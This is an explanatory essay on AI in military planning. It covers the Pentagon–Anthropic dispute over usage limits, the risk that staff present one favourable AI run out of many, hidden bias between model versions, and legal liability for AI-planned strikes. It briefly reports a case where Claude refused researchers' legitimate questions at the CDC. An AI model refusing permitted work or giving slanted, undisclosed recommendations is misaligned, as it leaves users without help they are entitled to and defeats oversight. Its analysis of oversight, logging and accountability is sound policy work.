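The Kaiser had the authority to turn his army east on 1 August 1914, but he had no current plan for doing it. In 1913 the general staff had stopped updating its plan for a full eastern deployment. Some 11,000 trains were about to run on timetables that the staff had spent years preparing. Moltke, the chief of staff, warned him that turning east would produce a disorderly crowd of armed men without supplies.

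The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle, the elder Helmuth von Moltke, would have given him a different answer. Late that night, a message from London showed that Britain was not offering to keep France out of the war, and the Kaiser let the western invasion proceed.

Moltke never disputed the Kaiser's right to decide, but his officers had chosen a year earlier which plans would exist, and only they could say how long a new one would take. An AI working for the Kaiser might have drafted an eastern deployment overnight, but it would have needed the timetables, which the staff's railway section kept. The army could then have constrained him by withholding them.

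### Leaders who can check their generals

Robert McNamara, who became U.S. defence secretary in 1961, gave civilians a tool of this kind before modern AI. His analysts compared weapons and forces by cost and effect, and often rejected the armed services' requests. One analyst, Alain Enthoven, reportedly told a general who questioned his inexperience that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general.

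An AI could help a leader in this way without being superhuman. Suppose a general who opposes an operation exaggerates how long it would take, gaining 4 points if the leader believes it and losing 10 if the leader finds out. Exaggerating benefits the general on average only if the chance of discovery is below 4 in 14, or about 29 per cent. An AI that exposed one exaggeration in three would make honesty the better choice. It would also sometimes contradict a general who was right, perhaps because only the general knew how tired the troops were.

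A leader could also stop asking the staff for plans, and would then no longer hear from people who might object. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the U.S. Army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Senior Pentagon officials publicly dismissed his estimate, but senators and voters had heard it. A president who got the same estimate from an AI could keep it private. The generals might not learn that the president had bypassed them until the orders arrived.

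### Generals who control the AI

Generals could use an AI to end arguments with ministers. A minister can question a general's judgement, but has no ready answer to the claim that the software simulated the campaign ten thousand times and this plan won most often. The general's staff would still have chosen which reports to give the AI, how much weight to give each criterion and which results to show the cabinet.

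Suppose an AI has a one in five chance of recommending a general's favourite plan each time it is run. If the staff runs it ten times, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one run will recommend that plan, and the general can present that run alone. Only someone with a record of all ten would know. The general may do this in good faith, since people easily believe that the run that agrees with them is the correct one.

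Secrecy makes an AI's advice harder to challenge, because a minister who saw only the final recommendation would have much less to question than Carl Kaysen had when he reviewed the US nuclear war plan SIOP-62.

### The levers and who can see them

Vendors can influence advice through training, usage limits, updates and access. The table sets these beside the levers that leaders and generals hold.

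| Who holds it | Lever | Who can see it used |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Ask the AI to check the staff's estimates | The leader's aides; generals only if someone tells them |
| Leaders | Take a plan from the AI without asking the staff | Generals, once the orders arrive |
| Generals | Choose the data, the weights and the results to present | The officers who run the system |
| Vendor | Train the model to favour or refuse certain things | The vendor's engineers; customers notice refusals but can miss a slant |
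| Vendor | Write usage limits into the contract | Both parties, and outsiders if the terms become public |
| Vendor | Replace the model with a new version | The customer, if it tests both versions |
| Vendor | Refuse to sell, or end the service | Every user, at once |

A vendor's actual power depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can usually monitor it, change it or switch it off. It may have none of these powers over a copy on a military network, and this became a central question in the Anthropic case.

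### The Pentagon and Anthropic

U.S. defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 national security users got their own version, Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million with those limits in place. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

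That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael. He believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He said the limits came from knowing how the models fail and were not meant to second-guess the military's expertise. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

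The Pentagon feared that a company could obstruct a lawful operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that officials worried people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations.

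On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company from military contracts, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the 27th, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations.

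The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase Claude out, so Central Command was still using it when the war with Iran began.

Hegseth formally based the designation on two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers the case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Former civilian heads of the armed services and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

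Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused a law about sabotage by an "adversary". She doubted that they feared sabotage, partly because Hegseth had also threatened to treat the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

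On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the second law covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a system, whatever their motive, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. RedState quotes him as accepting that Anthropic did this "with noble intentions". The majority also found that the company's refusal of a contract term, not its public statements, had led to the designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent.

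The broader designation remains blocked under Lin's injunction, but the appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its contracts, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit in October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse expected the full court to grant it, because the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

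### Which levers Anthropic had

The evidence in the California case shows that Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov than the Pentagon first claimed. The company could not read the military's prompts, and it could not alter the model or shut it down once the military had it. The usage limits were set only by contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see whether the military followed them. Each new version had to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested it before approving it.

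The government later gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The D.C. Circuit majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also relied on a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem.

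The majority was right that training is a form of control, but every vendor has that control over its own models. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing. Replacing Claude with a rival's model therefore changes which company does the training but doesn't make the model easier to inspect.

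If an AI plans campaigns, a bias in its recommendations would be more dangerous than a refusal, because officers notice when a model refuses. Suppose one version recommends attacking in 50 per cent of test crises, and its replacement does so in 60 per cent. Testers would need to run each version on about 390 crises to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. The Pentagon could run that many tests, but someone would first have to think of testing for aggression. The vendor might not know about the bias either.

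Neither of Anthropic's two prohibitions covered campaign planning or advice to leaders. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare might have applied to an AI that ordered attacks by itself, but not to one whose recommendations a general always approved. An "any lawful use" clause would not prevent bad plans either, since a campaign can be lawful and disastrous. Joel Thayer, of the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, defends the Pentagon's basic position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it, but objects when the vendor of a critical system keeps control over its lawful military uses.

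Thayer's argument is strong for decisions made during an operation. Voters cannot remove a company's executives, and a commander cannot wait for an executive to return a call. The argument is weaker against limits that the company states before anyone signs a contract, because the government can read them and buy elsewhere. Amodei had offered to help the government switch, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its vendor. She objected to the much wider penalties, such as telling every military contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic.

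### Partners instead of machine generals

Anthony King, who has also studied how modern generals command, argues in *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) that AI will not produce machine generals. He says armed forces use AI mainly to process data for planning, targeting and cyber operations. They need engineers to prepare the data and adapt the software, so they work closely with technology firms in what King calls a military-tech complex. For example, in June 2025 the U.S. Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Shyam Sankar of Palantir.

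The Anthropic dispute partly supports King's account. The Pentagon depended on Claude enough to keep using it in a war after calling its maker a security risk. But it found replacements within months and expelled Anthropic, which would not accept its terms. The government held the stronger position, at least while several firms could offer similar models. If only one company had a superhuman strategist, the government would find it much harder to replace its supplier.

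King's evidence comes from AI that helps human staffs, so it cannot rule out a system that plans better than they do. With such a system, officers would contribute less to the partnership, and the firm that trained the system would contribute more. Engineers who understood the system's failures might then know better than the chief of staff how reliable a war plan is.

### When a secret system is also opaque

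*The Double Black Box* (2025), by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, examines how AI can make national security decisions more opaque. Secrecy already hides these decisions from the public, and often from the legislature. When AI is involved, even officials with access to the secret information may not understand how the system reached its output.

Official secrecy and the difficulty of explaining an AI's decisions each make the other harder to deal with. Outside researchers often find a commercial model's flaws by experimenting with it, but they cannot experiment with a classified one. Officials with clearance can, but they may be unable to tell a committee why the model recommended a blockade over a landing. In an ordinary secret programme, a legislator can at least summon the person who knows the reasons for a decision, but perhaps nobody knows the reasons for an AI's plan. Outsiders also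 find it hard to tell whether an official is unable to explain a decision or is refusing to, which gives the executive an easy way to avoid questions.

A vendor that objects publicly can reveal some of what is kept secret. Anthropic's lawsuit put Pentagon emails and memos on the public record, including the terms that officials were demanding. But companies have commercial reasons to stay quiet, and the designation gave them another reason.

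### Remedies and their costs

A government with many vendors depends less on each one, but it has more models to evaluate. On 1 May, after the dispute, the Pentagon increased the number of vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry point out that it did not expand its capacity to evaluate the vendors' models to match. Pentagon strategy also calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release. If each vendor released four models a year, evaluators would receive a new one about every 11 days.

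Competition can also favour the most compliant vendor. Hegseth told Anthropic that other companies had never raised its concerns. Having more suppliers would protect the Pentagon from any one vendor's veto, but might leave fewer vendors willing to object. Eight models might not give eight independent opinions either, because models from different companies share many errors.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a government can remove most of a vendor's control over a model by running a fixed copy on its own network. The contract could also give the government the right to keep using that copy if the company withdraws. But the copy would become outdated, and the government would have to guard it closely because an enemy who stole it could practise against it.

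The government would have to train a model itself to remove the vendor's influence over training. This would be expensive, and the result might be weaker than the best commercial models. It would also move the power to shape the model from a company to officials. A defence ministry could train its own assumptions into the model, and no outside engineer would be in a position to notice them.

The head of government, the defence ministry and the foreign ministry could each have an AI, built on different models, to criticise the others' plans. Such an adviser would have helped the Kaiser only if it could have seen the railway timetables. These offices would therefore need the same data as the generals, but each additional office with access to war plans is another place they could leak from.

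The United States tried something similar with people. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, write a competing estimate of Soviet strength using the agency's secret files. Team B forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. The critics were known for taking a hard line on Moscow, and a president could choose a rival AI because it takes a hard line too. A second opinion is most useful when whoever chooses its source doesn't want a particular answer.

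The U.S. Congress could create an office to examine war plans, much as it created its own budget office in 1974 so that it would not depend on the president's figures. Staff with security clearances could question the military's AI or run one of their own. Before voting on a war, members could then ask what the AI had predicted about casualties. Congress would have to keep paying for the office and tolerate its unwelcome findings. In 1995 it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science.

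Deeks has suggested treating some high-risk uses of AI in national security like covert action. U.S. law requires the president to approve each covert operation in writing and notify the intelligence committees, or in extraordinary cases only eight leading members of Congress. Applying this process to AI would reduce the risk of leaks and leave a named person responsible for the decision. But eight members without technical staff could do little more than learn that the system existed.

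All these checks work better if the system keeps a complete log of its inputs, settings and answers, including the runs that nobody presented. A log would expose a general who showed the cabinet one run out of ten, or a leader who reworded a question until the AI agreed. But the log would also be a valuable target for spies, and leaders who expected legislators to read it might stop asking the AI the most important questions, such as whether they were losing.

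## Who answers for a war that an AI planned?

People and states answer for a war that an AI planned, since no court can try a program. But international criminal law mostly punishes people who meant to cause harm or knew that they would. If an AI's plan kills civilians in a way that nobody on the staff foresaw, the state will usually have broken the law, but probably no individual will be guilty of a war crime. The same is true when humans plan carelessly. Using an AI also makes evidence harder to gather, because the reasons for a choice may lie inside a model rather than in meeting minutes and people's memories.

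### The city without water

Suppose an AI drafts a theatre commander's campaign to recapture a port. To stop enemy reinforcements, the plan calls for bombing three substations that power a railway. The substations also power the pumps that supply water to a city of 400,000 people, and any one of them can keep the pumps running. Officers review the strikes one at a time and find each lawful, because losing one substation would not stop the water. The commander approves the plan, the defence minister signs it, and the head of government, who decided to go to war, reads a summary.

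Aircraft destroy the substations over a week. The city's reservoirs are empty two days after the third strike, and 600 people die from drinking dirty water before engineers restore the power. A city engineering map shows where the pumps get their electricity, so anyone who had checked it could have predicted this.

### The duty of those who plan an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". According to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), they must verify that their targets are lawful, choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian losses, and refrain from attacks that would cause disproportionate civilian losses. They must also cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the law prohibits it and, if they have a choice of targets, pick the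 one that endangers civilians least.

The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol. But at a roundtable of the humanitarian law institute in Sanremo, a speaker from Israel's armed forces, giving his personal view, said it was widely accepted that customary law also requires certain precautions (IIHL 2021).

An AI cannot owe these duties. The commander who approves its plan decides upon the attack and therefore owes them. The officers who ran the AI and turned its draft into orders probably count as planners and so owe them too.

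In the water case, the review failed because officers assessed each strike separately. Once two substations were gone, destroying the third was certain to stop the pumps, so the officers reviewing that strike should have counted the loss of the city's water among the harms it would cause. *Principle of precautions*, published by the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, suggests that planners of cyberattacks assess the links between military and civilian networks and the secondary effects of an attack. The same assessment makes sense for bombs, and in this case one officer with a map could have done it. The commander therefore probably broke Article 57. This kind of failure is more likely if an AI chooses hundreds of strikes for their combined effect while people still check them one at a time.

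Breaking Article 57 is not automatically a crime. The *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, the treaty that created the court, makes it a war crime to intentionally starve civilians as a method of warfare by depriving them of what they need to survive. A disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker knows that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. The commander in the water case neither intended the deaths nor knew they would happen. A court-martial could still punish the commander for neglect under national law.

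Judges have also excused commanders who were honestly mistaken. In 1944 General Lothar Rendulic's troops devastated the Norwegian region of Finnmark as they retreated, because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him much further than they did. A U.S. tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948 because the destruction had seemed necessary given the information he had. A commander who believed an AI's mistaken estimate of civilian harm would make the same defence. The court would have to decide whether a commander who could easily have checked the estimate was entitled to believe it.

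### Why an AI is not a subordinate

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish, in some cases even if they did not know of them. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute* (Public.Law) makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under the commander's effective control if the commander "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" of them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or punish them. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

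Command responsibility requires a superior and a subordinate, as Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains, and an AI planner does not fit either role. Spadaro, in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that the doctrine presupposes a relationship between individuals, which differs from a person's control over a weapon. She was writing about autonomous weapons, but the argument applies at least as well to planning software. A commander can discipline a captain or refer the captain to prosecutors, but neither makes sense for a program.

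The doctrine still covers the people who carry out the plan. If an AI's plan calls for a brigade to drive villagers from their homes, soldiers who do so knowing that there is no military justification commit a crime. A commander who should have known about the crime and did nothing is also liable, even though an AI wrote the plan.

In the water case, however, the pilots thought they were cutting a railway, and the reviewers thought the pumps would keep running. No subordinate committed a crime, so Article 28 cannot make the commander liable for one.

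That would change once people learned the facts. Suppose hospitals report the water failure on the fifth day, and the AI then recommends bombing the depot that holds the repair equipment. Officers who have read the reports and still order that strike may well be committing a war crime. The commander would then be liable for failing to stop them, and could not easily claim to be powerless, because one order from a commander can halt a plan. A commander who had not read the reports might also be liable, if the circumstances should have prompted questions about the city.

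The minister would be harder to convict, because an unread report is not information that the minister has consciously disregarded. The law thus gives ministers some protection for knowing less, which becomes easier when they receive only an AI's one-page summary. Ministers lose this protection if they direct operations themselves, since Article 28 applies the stricter test to anyone "effectively acting as a military commander".

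### The decision to fight

Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute defines the crime of aggression as planning, preparing, initiating or executing an act of aggression that manifestly violates the UN Charter. Only a person able to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it. The listed acts include invasion, bombardment and blockading another state's ports, so a leader who chooses a blockade because an AI recommended it as the milder option could still be committing the crime.

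A head of government who orders an unlawful invasion has initiated it, even if an AI proposed the idea and wrote every order. The charge of aggression depends on whether the war manifestly violated the UN Charter, regardless of how many civilians died. A war of lawful self-defence is therefore not aggression.

The court's jurisdiction over aggression is narrow, though. It cannot try nationals of states outside the treaty for aggression, or anyone for aggression on those states' territory, unless the UN Security Council refers the case. Member states may also opt out. The United States, China and Russia have not joined, and each can veto a referral. Their leaders are therefore especially unlikely to face this charge, and these are the states most likely to have a superhuman strategist first.

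### What the state owes

A state is responsible for what its officials and armed forces do, whether or not any individual is found guilty. In the water case, the state probably owes compensation because its planners failed to take precautions. AI strengthens the case for judging states by results rather than intentions. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that the opacity of these systems makes a state's intentions difficult or sometimes impossible to determine.

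In the Australian National University's policy report, Ashley Deeks argues that a state probably breaks the law if it goes to war because an AI wrongly detected an attack, unless the state made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or has another recognised excuse. A government that had not tested its system against hacked data or against another country's system would struggle to show that its mistake was reasonable. Deeks acknowledges that the law on this is still at an early stage.

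States can also pay without admitting a breach. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that an honest mistake might not make it legally responsible. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died, but no American was convicted of a crime.

### Where liability runs out

The table applies these rules to the water case up to the moment the pumps stop. It also covers two parties whose roles are less obvious, the integrator who connected the AI to the headquarters' data and procedures, and the vendor that supplied the model.

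| | Subordinates' crimes (Article 28) | Precautions (Article 57) | Aggression (Article 8 bis) | Does the state answer for them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Not liable, because no subordinate committed a crime | Probably broke the duty, but lacked the knowledge that would make it a war crime | Unlikely, unless able to direct the state's military action | Yes |
| Minister | Not liable, for the same reason | May have broken the duty by signing the plan | Liable if the war was a manifest violation and the minister helped to direct it | Yes |
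| Head of government | Not liable, for the same reason | Not unless they decided on the strikes | Liable if the war was a manifest violation | Yes |
| Integrator | Commands no forces | Only if they helped plan the strikes | Does not direct the state | Yes, if a state employee or acting on its instructions |
| Vendor | Commands no forces | Normally has no part in planning | Does not direct the state | Usually not, but the state answers for using the model |

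Vendors are well protected from legal responsibility. *War Torts* concludes that programmers, designers and manufacturers of autonomous weapons are directly responsible only if they wilfully contributed to a crime. In 1948 U.S. tribunals at Nuremberg acquitted the directors of IG Farben and Krupp of crimes against peace, although their companies had supplied Germany's war. Suing vendors in civil court has not been easier. In 1992 a U.S. appeals court ruled against relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner, who had sued the United States and companies that helped build the Vincennes's combat system.

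### The people who connect the system

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) divides the people around a military AI into developers, who build it; users, such as ministers and generals; and integrators, who fit it into the organisation. Integrators may be project managers, lawyers, interface designers or security specialists. In the water case, integrators would have decided whether the AI received the city's water map, and whether a warning about civilian supplies appeared on the first screen or on the twelfth page of an annex.

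When integrators do their job well, hardly anyone notices them. The summary of NATO's AI strategy, for example, covers developing and using AI but mentions integration only in connection with making systems work together. In a 2025 draft of the article, Müller and colleagues observed that people commonly blame either "design faults" or "user error" when something goes wrong. The argument over the strike on the school in Minab likewise centred on mistakes by Maven's users.

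In March 2025 senior American officials discussed an imminent attack in Yemen on Signal, a commercial messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist. This happened because an official's phone had saved the journalist's number under someone else's name, not because anyone had broken the encryption. Müller and colleagues think that trained integrators would have caught the danger if anyone had consulted them.

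Integrators often have too little power to be fairly blamed. They need to understand both the software and the politics, but a minister can overrule them, and can fire them if they are outside consultants. Müller and colleagues warn that such differences in rank can keep integrators silent about risks, and recommend involving them before developers build the model and setting minimum standards for their responsibilities. In the water case, an integrator who had warned in writing that the water map was missing would deserve little blame. Whoever rejected the warning would have had the information that Article 57 expects planners to look for.

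### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for harm caused by a learning machine when nobody can fairly be blamed for it. The argument starts from the idea that people deserve blame only for what they could control and foresee. The developers of a learning system cannot predict everything it will do, and its users cannot follow how it reaches its outputs. Blaming the machine is pointless because it has no intentions or conscience. So nobody is at fault, even when somebody would have been if a human had planned the same harm.

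Critics reply that people choose to rely on a system and can be blameworthy for that choice. On this view, the commander in the water case could be blamed without having predicted the AI's mistake, because it was enough to know that the AI might make mistakes, that three strikes can do more together than separately, and that nobody had checked. This reply is convincing when checking is easy and the stakes are high. It is weaker when the user had good evidence that the system was reliable and no practical way to check it, because relying on it may then have been reasonable.

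The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects that human mistakes also go unpunished. *Countering the humans vs AWS narrative and the inevitable accountability gaps* (2025) disputes his conclusion but accepts that accidents are not war crimes when nobody had intent or knowledge. The record supports Heller on this point. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Investigators concluded that the crew had not known it was a hospital, and the U.S. military disciplined 16 people without charging anyone with a crime.

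Another reply is that AI makes too many people responsible. In the water case, the integrator may have omitted a map, the reviewers considered the strikes separately, the commander did not ask about their combined effects, and the minister signed after reading one page. All of them did something wrong, and it is hard to decide how much each should answer for.

Some philosophers would accept a few gaps in responsibility, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare people part of its moral burden. In decisions about war, this is dangerous. Toni Erskine, who led the Australian National University's project, warns of "misplaced responsibility", the reassuring illusion that AI tools can replace leaders as responsible agents. She fears that this illusion would make starting a war seem more permissible.

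The critics are right about blame in the water case, since several people could easily have prevented the deaths. But Matthias's argument still describes the criminal law fairly well, because none of those people did enough wrong, with enough knowledge, to be convicted of a war crime.

### Taking responsibility in advance

In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, Mitja Sienknecht proposes a way to close the responsibility gap before a war begins. She defines "proxy responsibility" as one actor taking responsibility for the decisions of another actor, or a machine, that cannot bear responsibility itself. She suggests an AI oversight body to advise on decisions to use force, with links to the armed forces, politicians, lawyers and industry. Its members would include experts in law, ethics and technology, as well as integrators, developers and people from civil society. She argues that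 such a body would create the conditions for assigning proxy responsibility to individuals.

In the water case, the body might have named one officer to answer for the AI's estimates of civilian harm. That officer would have had a personal reason to ask for the water map. The officer could be dismissed for careless estimates, but accepting the role would not make them criminally guilty, because courts convict people only for what they did and knew.

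The body might also make things worse, because Sienknecht gives it only an advisory role, and a minister could ignore its warnings or use its approval as an excuse. A committee of fifteen can also make blame as hard to assign as a machine can. The proposal would work better if the named officer could delay a plan until someone had answered their questions, though in a fast campaign the delay could lead to deaths.

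### What a legislature can ask

Legislators can act without proving a crime. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, an American president who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war must report to Congress within 48 hours. The report must explain the circumstances, the legal authority, and the estimated scope and duration. Unless Congress approves, the forces must generally leave within 60 days, with up to 30 more for a safe withdrawal, though presidents have often disputed the law. The law does not require a president to disclose that an AI estimated the duration.

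Britain has no such statute, but its government has sometimes asked Parliament first. After a chemical attack in Syria, the House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 on 29 August 2013 against a motion on military action there, and the government did not strike. Ministers had published an intelligence assessment that the Syrian regime was "highly likely" to be responsible. Members could ask who had made that judgement and compare it with the mistaken assessments before the Iraq war.

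If a government relied on an AI's judgement in proposing a war, legislators could still question the people who used it. They could ask what the government had asked the AI, what information the AI lacked, how often it had been wrong, and which officials disagreed. The most revealing question would be why the minister thinks the war is right, apart from the AI's recommendation. A minister who cannot answer has deferred to the AI, and the legislature can then reasonably refuse to vote for the war.

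Inquiries held after a war need records. Britain's Iraq Inquiry, which began in 2009 and reported in 2016, used private notes, minutes and testimony to reconstruct who had known what. It found that the government had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. In the Australian National University's report, Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis argue that AI would make such work harder. A model's output is clearly documented, and an organisation can point to it as the deciding factor, but investigators cannot audit particular steps between the data and the output. Erskine and Davis fear that states would lose some of their ability to learn from past decisions.

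Voters can remove the leader who relied on the AI. The day after American voters gave the opposition control of Congress in November 2006, largely out of anger over Iraq, President George W. Bush announced that his defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, would leave. After a failed AI-planned war, a leader might announce the model's replacement as if dismissing a general. A dismissed general can tell a committee or a newspaper that the leader ignored a warning, but a discarded model's warnings can come to light only if someone has kept a record of them.

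### The records an inquiry would need

To assign responsibility for an AI-planned campaign, investigators would need the same complete log of the AI's inputs, settings and answers that would help to keep generals and leaders honest. They would also need at least:

- a working copy of the exact model and the software around it
- the scoring rules, and a list of the data that integrators left out
- the screens and summaries that the commander, minister and head of government actually saw
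- the legal reviews, showing whether reviewers assessed the strikes separately or together
- the commander's own assessment, any changes to the plan, written objections, and the time between recommendation and approval
- test results and the vendor's warnings about known flaws

Deeks recommends open reviews of AI errors, modelled on those for civilian casualties, and contracts that give defence ministries a clear view of a system's training, data and limits. States that use force in self-defence must tell the UN Security Council, but Müller and colleagues find it entirely unclear whether using AI in the decision changes what they must report.

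With these records, investigators could repeat the decision with one fact changed, which they cannot do with human witnesses. In the water case, they would first check whether the model had the city's map. If it did not, they could add the map and run the model again many times. If the new plans spare the third substation, the main fault lies in the missing data, and the integrators and the officers who accepted the system without the map should explain the omission. If the model still recommends all three strikes, the scoring rule may have given too little weight to civilian deaths, which would be a matter for whoever set or approved the rule. If the model had the map from the start and its output included a warning about the water, investigators should ask why nobody read or acted on the warning.

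Such tests require the copy to run years later. The Iraq Inquiry reported 13 years after the invasion. In that time, a vendor might withdraw the model, lose the surrounding software or go out of business. An archive independent of the vendor and the military would have to keep the whole system working. It would also need to save drafts and messages as officials write them, before they can be deleted, because some of the messages in the Yemen chat were set to disappear.

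## Should leaders defer to a strategist that has proved better?

Leaders would have good reason to follow a proven AI strategist on how to fight a war, but much less reason to follow it on whether to fight or what to fight for. Even on how to fight, one rare and disastrous error can cancel the gains from many better plans, so a good average record is not enough to justify deferring to it. Overruling the AI whenever its plan looks wrong is a poor safeguard, because in experiments where the AI performs better than people, those who can overrule it usually do worse than the AI alone.

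### The case for deference

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the most influential account of when one person should obey another. In *The Problem of Authority*, he describes the problem as how to justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He saw authority as a service to the people who obey it. His main test, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), is whether you would act better on the reasons you already have by following someone's directives than by judging for yourself. By this test, a hiker in thick fog who wants to get home safely should follow a guide who knows the mountain, because the guide's directions serve the hiker's own purpose.

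A head of government at war already has reasons to protect the country, lose few soldiers and spare civilians. If the leader would act on those reasons better by following an AI's plans than by relying on their own choices, Raz's test favours following the AI. Raz also thought that directives should be based on reasons that already apply to the people who follow them. An AI planner that counts captured territory but ignores the risk of a wider war fails this condition, even if its plans usually succeed in taking territory.

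The case for deferring is stronger because more people would die under a worse plan. Suppose the AI's plans succeed 80 per cent of the time and the staff's plans 60 per cent, and a failed campaign leads to 5,000 more deaths than a successful one. Over ten campaigns, a leader who insists on the staff's plans can expect two more failures and 10,000 more deaths. Soldiers can't refuse a lawful order because a better plan exists, so leaders who choose the worse plan owe them a better reason than pride in human judgement. Leaders owe civilians the same care, but this supports following the AI only if "success" takes civilian deaths into account, since an AI that wins more often by shelling cities may not be better.

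### Why a directive replaces your own judgement

Raz also argued, more controversially, that a legitimate directive replaces the reasons it has already taken into account, so the person following it should not weigh it against those reasons again.

Suppose an AI choosing between attacking and holding picks the right option 80 per cent of the time, the staff do so 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree 44 per cent of the time, with the AI right in 32 per cent of all cases and the staff in 12. A leader who always follows the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. A leader who sides with the staff in half of the disagreements, without knowing which ones the AI got wrong, is right only 70 per cent of the time. In this example, listening to both sides loses half of the AI's advantage over the staff, even though it feels more responsible.

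Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this the track-record argument and thinks it fails for AI. An AI may lack a fact that the leader knows, but its record of success encourages the leader to assume that it has considered everything. It also shows few signs of doubt that might warn a user. A leader who drops their own reasons in favour of an unexplained output has no basis for noticing a mistake. Lange would have leaders weigh the AI's output as a strong reason alongside their own. In practice this is closer to Raz's view than it sounds, because Lange also wants people to follow a reliable AI by default and to withhold trust only on certain grounds.

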